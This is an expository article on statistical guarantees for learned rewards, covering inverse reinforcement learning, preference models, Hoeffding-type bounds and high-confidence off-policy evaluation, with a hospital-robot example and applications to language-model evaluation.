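# Statistical guarantees for learned rewards under distribution shift and demonstrator error

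## What a guarantee about a learned reward promises

In reward learning, an algorithm infers an artificial system's objective from what people do, instead of a programmer writing it as a formula. People demonstrate a task or choose between pairs of outcomes, and the algorithm estimates a reward, which is a function that gives higher scores to the situations and actions those people seem to want. A second algorithm then searches for behaviour that scores well. The estimate rests on a finite amount of data, so it will be wrong somewhere, and researchers have developed several bodies of theory to try to quantify how much worse the error can make the resulting behaviour.

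Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that learned from human demonstrations how to lift patients out of bed. Before putting the robot to work, the hospital would want a high-confidence limit on how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, judged by what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. If the limit is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations. Such limits are hard to obtain. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC* that researchers typically do not know when a given reward-learning algorithm will, with high probability, learn a reward that is safe to optimise.

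### Rewards, policies and returns

Most of this theory describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and dynamics, which give the probabilities of the possible next states for each state s and action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. An MDP also has a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step.

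A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it can expect to collect, usually with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards:

V(π; R) = expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The same policy has different returns under different rewards, hence the R in the notation. Write R* for the true reward, the unknown function that expresses what the demonstrator or rater wants. The policy loss of π is then

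loss(π) = highest V(π′; R*) over all policies π′, minus V(π; R*).

Papers also call this quantity regret, suboptimality or expected value difference. It is zero for an optimal policy and positive for anything worse.

A common simplification is to treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes spent or patients woken. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected totals under the policy. Anyone who knows the dynamics can compute those totals, so only the weights remain to be learned.

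### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP without its reward. Usually many rewards explain the trajectories equally well. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

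To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs a behaviour model, which is an assumed rule for how a reward produces the demonstrator's actions. The simplest rule is that the demonstrator acts optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical assumption in IRL. Under it, the data narrow the candidates to the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal. Brown and Niekum use a softer rule, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(c·Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and c represents how much the analyst trusts the demonstrator. The demonstrator picks at random when c = 0, and mistakes become rare as c grows.

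Comparisons need a behaviour model too. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply to the ratings that train language models. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two responses, a rater prefers x with probability

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

When two options have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The option with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them. Comparisons therefore cannot recover the absolute level of the rewards, and Zhu and colleagues set it by convention.

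### Two routes through a ward

A small example will serve throughout. A hospital robot carries medicine across a ward at night. Route A takes 4 minutes and disturbs 3 patients. Route B takes 9 minutes and disturbs none. The true cost of a trip, which is the reward with its sign reversed, is

w_t × minutes + w_d × patients disturbed,

where neither weight is negative and the two sum to 1. The last condition fixes the scale. Multiplying both weights by ten would leave every choice as it was and multiply every policy loss by ten, so without some such rule "a loss of 2" has no meaning. Brown and Niekum normalise their weights for the same reason.

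Since w_d = 1 − w_t, route A costs 4w_t + 3(1 − w_t) = 3 + w_t, and route B costs 9w_t. Route B costs no more than route A when 9w_t ≤ 3 + w_t, that is, when w_t ≤ 3/8.

| Weight on time, w_t | Cost of A | Cost of B | Policy loss of A | Policy loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/8 | 3.375 | 3.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

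Suppose a nurse who always takes the better route under her own weights takes route B. Her choice shows only that w_t is at most 3/8, which means she would accept a delay of at least 5/3 of a minute to spare one patient. A robot that copies her has a policy loss of zero whatever the exact weight. A robot that takes route A has a loss of 3 − 8w_t, which could be anything from 0 to 3.

### What the probability ranges over

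The bounds share one form: under assumptions A, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) gives a general version, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is its output, and g measures undesirable behaviour. Setting g to policy loss minus ε gives the form above. The requirement applies to the algorithm, which must rarely return something bad; an individual policy is either bad or not. In the paper's simulations of insulin dosing for diabetes, g measured whether a new treatment policy led to more low blood sugar than the current one, and over 200 trials the algorithm never returned a policy that did.

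"With probability 95%" can refer to quite different things, though, and papers on learned rewards use at least three of them.

The probability in a confidence bound is over repeated data sets, with the true reward and the dynamics held fixed. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains a 95% confidence interval this way: if the same experiment were repeated endlessly, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. A hospital has one data set and one interval, which either contains the true value or doesn't. The hospital can still know that it used a method that seldom fails, and for many purposes that is what it wants to know. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* therefore seems to go too far in calling the interval's meaning impossible to describe once actual numbers have replaced the formula.

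A credible bound treats the data as fixed and the unknown reward as random. The reward follows a posterior distribution, which is a prior opinion updated by the likelihood that the behaviour model assigns to the data. We can then give the probability that this particular bound is right, but *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* stresses that we can do so only in light of the stipulated prior. In the ward example, suppose the nurse takes route B. Under a uniform prior on w_t, the probability that w_t is at most 1/4 is then (1/4)/(3/8), or 67%. Under a prior that leans towards valuing time, with density 2w_t, it is (1/16)/(9/64), or 44%. A hundred more trips by route B would not change either figure, because an optimal nurse makes the same choice every time. By contrast, the rule "report w_t ≤ 3/8 after B and w_t ≥ 3/8 after A" is right in every repetition and needs no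 prior.

Brown and Niekum's bound contains two probabilities. The first, α, is a share of the posterior over rewards, and they look for the loss that the policy stays under for that share, say 95%. The second, δ, covers the error in estimating that loss from a finite number of rewards sampled from the posterior. Neither accounts for how the result would vary with a new set of demonstrations, so 1 − δ is not an ordinary confidence level over demonstrations.

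The probability in a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is over repeated draws of the data, and the guarantee is made before the data are collected. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) calls an algorithm (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy with loss at most ε after at most N(ε, δ) episodes. N must suffice for every MDP in the stated class. A confidence bound is computed from whatever data are available and may be too wide to be useful, whereas a PAC guarantee fixes the tolerance ε and states how many episodes are enough to meet it. For a finite MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Steier gives this number as SAH³/ε², up to constants and logarithms. With ten states, two actions, ten steps and a tolerance of 1 on returns of up to 10, the formula gives about 20,000 episodes.

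### The Hoeffding bound

Many of these guarantees get their δ from the same inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. His collected works reprint the paper as Hoeffding (1994), *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*.

Suppose a policy makes n independent runs, whose returns Xᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and have the same expected value μ. The average return X̄ may exceed μ by chance, and the question is how likely it is to exceed μ by t or more.

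Take any positive number s. The average exceeds μ by t exactly when exp(s·Σ(Xᵢ − μ)) reaches exp(snt). Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level to its mean divided by that level, so

Pr(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−snt) × E[exp(s·Σ(Xᵢ − μ))].

Because the runs are independent, the expectation on the right splits into a product of n expectations, one per run. Hoeffding's lemma, which TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* presents as the key step, limits each of them: a variable with mean zero, confined to an interval of width b, has E[exp(sX)] ≤ exp(s²b²/8). Here b = 1, and the whole right-hand side is at most exp(−snt + ns²/8). The value of s is free. Choosing s = 4t makes the exponent as small as possible and leaves

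Pr(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²),

which is the one-sided formula in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* for variables between 0 and 1. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ X̄ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. A margin of 0.1 therefore takes 3.0/(2 × 0.01), or about 150 runs. If a robot averages 0.72 over 150 runs, the hospital can report an expected return of at least 0.62. Bounding the return from both above and below splits δ between the two bounds, which raises the number of runs to 185.

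Increasing precision takes many more runs than increasing confidence. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of runs needed to 231, while halving the margin to 0.05 at 95% confidence raises it to 600. The number of runs also grows with the square of the range of the returns, so a width of 10 instead of 1 requires a hundred times as many. This becomes a serious problem for importance sampling, which reweights old data to evaluate a new policy.

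The derivation is also valid only if the policy was chosen before looking at the data. If an analyst scores 100 candidate policies and keeps the one with the best average, that average is probably too high. The standard correction is to give each candidate a hundredth of δ, so that all 100 bounds hold together with 95% confidence. This raises the number of runs needed per candidate from 150 to 381. Searching an infinite class of functions requires the same correction, but with the number of candidates replaced by the number of appreciably different functions, which Steier calls the covering number.

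### Return, distance and loss

Nothing in Hoeffding's inequality requires that Xᵢ measure something worth having. So it is worth asking of any bound what, exactly, it limits.

Some guarantees bound a policy's return under a known reward. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compute a lower confidence bound on a new policy's return from the records of older policies. In one test, on online advertising, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The records contain these rewards, so the bound applies to clicks. If the company should have cared about something else, the bound is still correct for clicks but doesn't show how well the policy serves that other goal.

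Other bounds limit the distance between two rewards, typically the learned one and the true one. A small distance sounds reassuring. Whether it should reassure anyone depends on the distance, as a case adapted from Skalse and colleagues shows:

- True reward: +0.001 for action x, −0.001 for action y.
- Learned reward: −0.001 for action x, +0.001 for action y.

No value is off by more than 0.002, yet a policy that optimizes the learned reward takes the worse action every time. The policy loss is also only 0.002, but that is the largest loss possible here. Because the scale of a reward is arbitrary, the small number doesn't show that the loss is minor.

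If the scale is fixed and the learned reward is within ε of the true reward at every step the system could ever take, switching between the two rewards changes any policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ). This error can affect both the best policy and the one the learner chose, so the policy loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the ward example, an error of 0.01 in w_t causes a loss of at most 0.08. But rewards learned from data on human behaviour are usually accurate only on average over the situations in the data. Suppose action x is worth 0.5 and appears in 999 of 1,000 records, while action y is worth 0 and appears once. A learned reward that is correct on x but gives y a score of 1 has an average error of 0.001. A policy that maximises this reward always takes y and loses 0.5.

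Zhu and colleagues proved that a standard method can produce a poor policy however much data it has. In their four-action problem, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward converges to the truth along the directions that the comparisons cover, but the policy that maximises the estimate has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1. A cautious variant, which penalises actions that the data cover poorly, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in the same problem.

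A better distance can repair part of this. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose one called EPIC, which ignores changes that never alter the best policy, such as a positive rescaling, and then measures the correlation between what remains of the two rewards. It runs from 0 to 1. They prove that the loss from optimising one reward in place of the other is at most

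16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the reward by which one judges the loss, and K measures how badly the transitions used to compute D under-represent those that the two optimal policies produce. The constants are large. With ten states, two actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 200; if γ is 0.9 and ‖R‖ is 1, a distance of 0.01 gives a limit of 320. Rewards between −1 and 1 cannot produce a loss above 20 in that setting, so the bound is empty until D falls below about 0.0006. Choosing transitions closer to what the policies do lowers K, if anyone knows what the policies will do.

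Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies, and show that it does not limit the worst case over all pairs of policies. Their family of distances, STARC, bounds that worst case from above and below. However, STARC depends on the dynamics, which EPIC was designed to leave out so that one comparison can serve many environments.

A hospital would most like a bound on policy loss under the unknown reward R*, but this is the hardest bound to get. The returns of the robot's policy and the best policy both depend on R*, so neither can be observed. Arora and Doshi also conclude that the difference in value between policies is the best measure of IRL error, because rewards that look far apart can produce identical behaviour and rewards that look alike can produce very different behaviour. Other guarantees have different targets. For example, the PAC guarantee in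 *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) concerns the feasible reward set and no particular policy.

### Four assumptions

The "assumptions A" in the general form vary from theorem to theorem, but four of them do most of the work in what follows.

Realizability is the assumption that the true function lies in the class the learner searches. In the ward, it means that the nurse cares only about minutes and disturbed patients, in some fixed proportion. Steier calls this a strong assumption because it requires the modeller to have chosen the right class.

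Inferring "w_t is at most 3/8" from "she went by B" depends on a correct behaviour model, in this case that the nurse always takes the route with the higher reward. Brown and Niekum's softer rule instead assumes that people err in the way its formula describes, at a rate set by c, which the analyst supplies.

Fixed dynamics means that actions lead to the same places after deployment as before, so route A still takes 4 minutes. Gleave and colleagues give an example of how a learned reward can fail when the dynamics change. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While the agent can reach A, its behavior doesn't reveal the mistake. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

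Coverage is how well the data represent the situations the policy will meet and the actions it will take in them. Steier measures it by comparing how often the best policy visits a situation and takes an action there with how often that pair appears in the data, and taking the largest value of this ratio over all pairs. A pair that makes up 20% of the best policy's experience and 1% of the data has a ratio of 20, and the amount of data a guarantee needs grows with the largest ratio. If the best policy does something the data never show, the ratio is infinite. For example, if a hospital's robot has only ever taken route B, its logs contain no evidence of how long route A takes or whom the robot would wake along it, and another thousand trips by route B would not add any.

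## Bounding a new policy's return from old data

If the ward robot sometimes takes route A and sometimes route B, its log contains evidence about other policies, including ones nobody has tried. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from such a log, and high-confidence off-policy evaluation adds a lower bound on that return that holds with a stated probability. The policy that produced the log is the logging policy, π_b (also called the "behaviour policy"), and the new one is π_e.

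The method needs a recorded reward for every trip in the log. Suppose the ward manager scores each trip and the scores measure what the hospital cares about. Replacing them with a learned reward raises separate problems, discussed later.

### Reweighting the log

A trajectory τ is the full record of one episode: its states, actions and rewards. Its probability under a policy π is a product of factors, one for each thing that happened:

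p_π(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(r₁, s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

Only the π factors depend on the policy. Dividing the trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the logging policy therefore cancels everything else:

w(τ) = p_e(τ) / p_b(τ) = product over steps of π_e(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ).

The importance weight of a logged trajectory τ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy that generated it. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues rescale each logged return G(τ) to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by its weight, and average the results. A trajectory that is twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one counts double. The analyst doesn't have to know the dynamics, because the same transition probabilities appear in both parts of the ratio and cancel.

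The average is right in expectation. Trajectories arrive with probability p_b(τ), so the expected weighted return is

Σ p_b(τ) × [p_e(τ)/p_b(τ)] × G(τ) = Σ p_e(τ) G(τ) = V(π_e).

The sum on the left covers only trajectories that the logging policy can produce. The two sides are equal if the logging policy gives some probability to every action the new policy might take, which is the support condition. Otherwise, the left side omits some of the new policy's trajectories. This can only lower the total, because no return is negative, so a lower bound computed from it remains valid, as Thomas and colleagues point out. For a robot that has only taken route B, the lower bound on "always take A" is zero or less, which is correct but gives the hospital no information about that policy's return.

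### Ten trips a night

The method's main difficulty is that weights multiply across steps. Suppose the robot makes ten trips a night, tossing a fair coin before each to choose between A and B, and the hospital wants to evaluate a policy that always takes B. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for a trip by B and 0 for a trip by A. A night of ten B trips therefore has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and every other night has a weight of zero, so the estimate depends entirely on about one night in a thousand.

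When the hospital runs the new policy itself, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence after 150 nights. With a range of 1,024 instead of 1, the same margin requires 1,024² times as many nights, about 157 million, or 430,000 years. Each additional trip per night would multiply the required number of nights by four.

Much of this requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality being loose, since it uses only the range. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the variance observed in the sample, and its range term shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. If every night of ten B trips returned 0.7, the weighted returns would have a variance of about 500, and a margin of 0.1 would take roughly 530,000 nights. This is far fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires, but still about 3,500 times as many as direct testing needs.

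### Cutting off the upper tail

In many problems the largest possible weight is astronomically large and almost never occurs. Thomas and colleagues exploit this by capping every weighted return X at a threshold c, so that Y = min(X, c). Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. With one threshold for all trajectories, their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

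V(π_e) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2·Var(Y)·ln(2/δ) / n),

where Var(Y) is the sample variance. The largest possible weight has disappeared, and c has taken its place. A small c discards much of the return, while a large one widens the margin. The analyst must also fix c without looking at the data that go into the bound, so the authors choose it on a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound on the rest.

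They compared four inequalities on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The log held 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps. A weighted return could in principle exceed a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

| Inequality | What it uses | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
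| Hoeffding | range | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | range and sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | the sorted sample | 0.055 |
| Capped Bernstein | capped values and their variance | 0.154 |

Returns here lie between 0 and 1, so the top two bounds are uninformative. Anderson's bound is usable, but it requires all trajectories to come from a single logging policy. The best threshold for the capped bound was about 100.

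The digital marketing test was closer to practice, although it ran on a simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. At each of 20 steps, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement based on 31 numbers describing the visitor. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million logged trajectories, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's return was 0.077, barely above the old policy's return. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so a log of this size was realistic for the company, though it would not be for a hospital.

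Capping the weights does not help with the ward robot, because its entire estimate comes from weights of 1,024. A cap of 100 would discard at least six-sevenths of the return on any night that scores 0.7 or more.

### Getting by with less data

Per-decision importance sampling improves the bound and keeps it valid by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own step. The score for the third trip, for example, cannot depend on the route of the fourth, so it needs only the first three ratios. If each of the ten trips contributes at most 0.1 to the night's return, the largest possible weighted total falls from 1,024 to (2 + 4 + … + 1,024)/10, or 204.6, and the number of nights Hoeffding's inequality requires falls from 157 million to 6.3 million. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined a normalised version of this estimator with the capped inequality on a marketing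 problem. From 100,000 trajectories he obtained a lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's click rate, above the old policy's observed 0.00432. The new policy's actual rate was about 0.00496.

A doubly robust estimator adds a model's predictions. Let q̂(s, a) be the model's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following π_e afterwards, and let v̂(s) be the average of q̂ over π_e's actions. For one trajectory, the formula that Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derive can be rearranged as

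v̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ wₜ × [rₜ + γ v̂(sₜ₊₁) − q̂(sₜ, aₜ)],

where wₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. The estimate starts from the model's prediction and adds the model's errors along the logged trajectory, suitably weighted. A good model has small errors, so the large weights multiply small numbers. A bad model does not bias the result, because averaging wₜ q̂(sₜ, aₜ) over the logging policy's actions gives exactly wₜ₋₁ v̂(sₜ), whatever q̂ is, and the model's contributions cancel. The name refers to having two chances: the estimate tends to be good if either the model is accurate or the logging probabilities are correct.

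Exact bounds are still possible if the analyst builds the model from separate data and can limit its errors in advance. However, the capped inequality no longer applies directly, because it requires non-negative values and the corrections can be negative.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. For the ward robot, this amounts to averaging the returns from the nights on which it happened to take B ten times. Weighting this way sharply reduces the variance but biases the estimate in small samples. With a single trajectory, it estimates the logging policy's return instead of the new policy's. The weighted doubly robust estimator of Thomas and Brunskill has the same kind of bias, which shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

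Student's t-test treats the average weighted return as normally distributed. In the ward example, with returns of 0.7, it would give a margin of 0.1 after about 136,000 nights. The bootstrap resamples the log many times with replacement and uses the spread of the resulting estimates. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tested both methods on artificial data with a heavy upper tail. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true mean in at most 5% of trials. The bound from the capped inequality never exceeded it in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% as the sample grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5%. In a longer run, Thomas found the bootstrap's error rate slightly above 5%. The 2015 paper calls methods like the t-test and the bootstrap "semi-safe", meaning that they would be safe if one reasonable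 but false assumption were true.

A thousand nights of coin tosses have a 38% chance of including no night of ten B trips, and every weighted return is then zero. If zero is the worst possible return, the t-test bound is merely pessimistic. But if the hospital has entered costs as negative rewards, zero is the best possible return, and the t-test gives it as the bound with no margin. In preliminary tests for *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) found overconfident bootstrap bounds when they did not rescale, and they rescaled the returns or rewards throughout.

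They also combined the bootstrap with learned models of the dynamics. They fitted a model to each resampled log and simulated the new policy in it, which avoids importance weights. In two simulated control tasks, this generally gave tighter bounds from fewer trajectories than importance weighting did. But when the true dynamics lay outside the class of models, the bound converged to the wrong value. The value was too low in that test, but it could as easily have been too high, and their limit on the bias was too loose to correct the bound by subtracting it.

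Models help because they can pool data from trajectories that reach the same state in different ways. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with finitely many states, where counts of observed transitions serve as the model. The estimate's error depends on how much more often the new policy visits each state and action at each step than the old one did, rather than on a product over steps. If the ward robot's earlier trips have no effect on later ones, the variance is only double that of direct testing. The method requires the recorded state to contain everything relevant about the past, and its intervals are valid only in the limit of large samples.

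| Method | Exact bound from a finite sample? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or per-decision weighting with Hoeffding or a Bernstein inequality | Yes |
| Doubly robust estimate with a range-based inequality | Yes, if the model is independent of the data and its errors have a known limit |
| Weighted or weighted doubly robust estimate with the bootstrap | No |
| t-test | No |
| Bootstrap with a learned model | No |

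Some finite-sample intervals avoid products of ratios. In *CoinDICE*, Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) prove one that doesn't require the logging probabilities, but it assumes that the chosen features can represent the new policy's value function. The discussion of realizability covers the case where they can't.

### Testing a policy before using it

So far the new policy has been given in advance. A hospital would more likely use the log to search for a better policy, and would then normally have to divide δ among all the candidates.

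Thomas and colleagues divide the log instead. The user chooses a minimum acceptable return, often an estimate of the current policy's return, and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It puts a fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. Using only the training set, it picks a single candidate, preferring the policy with the highest predicted return among those it expects to pass the test.
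3. It computes a 1 − δ lower bound on the candidate's return from the test set.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The test data played no part in choosing the candidate, so the bound exceeds the candidate's true return with probability at most δ. The algorithm can return an unacceptable policy only when that happens. This guarantee holds however badly the search overfits the training set, although overfitting does affect how often the algorithm returns a policy at all.

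To limit overfitting, the algorithm can stay near the current policy by mixing a proportion α of a new policy with 1 − α of the current one, choosing α by cross-validation within the training set. Mixing also slows the growth of the largest weight with the horizon. If the ward robot moves only halfway from coin tosses to always taking B, it takes B with probability 0.75 and the largest ratio is 1.5. The largest weight over ten trips is then about 58, and the number of nights required by Hoeffding's inequality falls from 157 million to 500,000.

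On mountain car, the exact version found an improvement from 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. A version that repeated the procedure as new data came in could improve the policy with as few as 50 trajectories when it used the bootstrap. Across all repeated runs, the observed rate of wrong approvals was zero in two of the three test problems and below 0.6% in mountain car, compared with the 5% allowed. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one wrong approval over k rounds can be as high as kδ. The repeated version used in the experiments also kept old test data that had influenced later candidates, a small breach of independence accepted to get larger test sets.

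Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended this idea beyond low returns by requiring that an algorithm rarely produce a bad result. They called algorithms that meet this requirement Seldonian, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon. Such algorithms typically run a safety test on held-out data. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would meet the requirement, so it also matters how much data an algorithm needs before it returns something useful. Returning no solution is harmless only if the hospital has an acceptable policy to fall back on.

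### What the exact bound needs

The exact bound depends on five conditions:

- The log contains the actual rewards, and the returns have known limits.
- The analyst knows the probability with which the logging policy chose each action. Errors compound: if the robot really took B with probability 0.6 and the analyst assumes 0.5, the estimate for ten trips is 1.2¹⁰, or about six, times too high.
- The logging policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take. Without this, the lower bound remains valid for non-negative returns but may be useless.
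- The trajectories are independent. If one restless patient stays on the ward for a month, thirty nights contain less evidence than the formula assumes.
- The environment stays the same between logging and deployment. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are otherwise only approximate, and a later section takes up this case.

The bound doesn't require a model of the dynamics. It also doesn't require realizability, because it doesn't involve estimating a value function that might lie outside the learner's class. The recorded observations must include everything that influenced the logging policy's choices, but they don't have to describe the full state of the ward.

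### Unrecorded reasons

A robot can log its own action probabilities, and its software responds only to what it measures, whereas people can also respond to things that were never measured. Suppose nurses carried the medicine, one trip a night, and half of all nights were calm. Route A scores 0.9 on calm nights and 0.1 on restless ones, while route B always scores 0.6. Always taking A would average 0.5, which is worse than B.

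The nurses can hear how restless the ward is. They take A on 90% of calm nights and 10% of restless ones, but the log records only the route and the score. Overall they take A half the time, so an analyst gives each A trip a weight of 2. The estimate for always taking A converges to

2 × (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82.

With 10,000 trips, Hoeffding's 95% lower bound would be about 0.80 for a policy whose true return is 0.5. More data would make the analyst more certain of the wrong number. The proof fails because the probability of taking A was either 0.9 or 0.1, never 0.5. Weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1 would give the correct answer, but only someone who knew which nights were calm could assign them.

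This is confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the choice and the outcome. A doubly robust estimator doesn't remove it, since a model fitted to the same log would also predict 0.82 for route A. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a learned model may be the only option when the log shows doctors' treatments but not the probability of each choice. Such a model doesn't need those probabilities, but its predictions are still confounded if the doctors also responded to symptoms that nobody recorded.

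Logs of language-model use have the same problem. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it, and rates its summaries generously. They propose adding a small experiment that assigns models at random, to measure how people score a given output in a given context when they did not choose the model. A simulator then reruns each candidate model on stored contexts, and its value is the average of the experimental scores over the model's outputs.

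The theorem shows that the experiment and the simulator together determine this value, even if the log is confounded. The large log only reduces estimation error. The result assumes that the choice of model affects the score only through the output, that the simulator reproduces what the model would write, and that the experiment covers such outputs. It applies only to single-round use, because in a long conversation a user's unrecorded traits shape what the model writes next. The theorem establishes what could be learned from unlimited data and does not bound the error of a small experiment.

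### Language models and agents

Importance weights are especially hard to use for text. If one language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) 1.1 times the probability that another does, the ratio over a thousand tokens exceeds 10⁴¹. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, found a case in which neither obstacle matters. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and keeps the one that a separate scoring function ranks highest. The analyst wants to know whether this improves the reward people care about, using a log with one ordinary response and one observed reward per prompt. If a proportion F of the model's responses score below the logged one, and ties are negligible, best-of-N produces that response N × Fᴺ⁻¹ times as often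 as the model alone does. The analyst can estimate this weight without token probabilities by drawing more responses and counting how many score lower.

The weight also never exceeds N, because the whole response counts as a single action. The authors' estimate of the weight is unbiased and has the same limit, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly if rewards are between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.1 would take about 9,600 prompts for N = 8 and 9.8 million for N = 256. The authors instead use a doubly robust estimator with large-sample intervals. In a simulation with a deliberately flawed reward predictor, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time for N = 8 and 94.0% for N = 256, while intervals based on the predictor alone never contained it.

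To choose N, the selection rule computes lower bounds on the improvement over the plain model that are valid for all candidate values of N at once, then picks the value with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it falls back to N = 1, much as the safety test returns "No Solution Found". On grade-school mathematics problems, this rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the value with the highest estimated return. However, its "no-harm" guarantee is asymptotic, so the stated probability is correct only in the limit of many prompts.

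The horizon problem returns in full for agents that act over many turns. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured the ratios between logging and evaluation agents on four benchmarks, including online shopping and household tasks described in text. The ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. They therefore train a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. The new agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation, and the two alternate until the episode ends.

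The next test measured how well each method ranked agents of different quality, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect order and −1 means reversed order. The world model averaged 0.82 over six comparisons. Weighted importance sampling averaged 0.48, partly because numbers too small for the computer to represent created accidental ties that raised its score. The doubly robust estimator averaged −0.15, and ordinary importance sampling averaged −0.61.

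These results are encouraging for deciding which agent to test first, but the evidence is limited. Five of the six comparisons involved only five policies each, mostly the same agent with different amounts of random action mixed in. In one of those five, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. A correct ranking also doesn't establish that any agent is good enough to deploy. The paper gives no bound on the error of the estimated return, and the rewards in its simulated episodes are predictions from a learned model.

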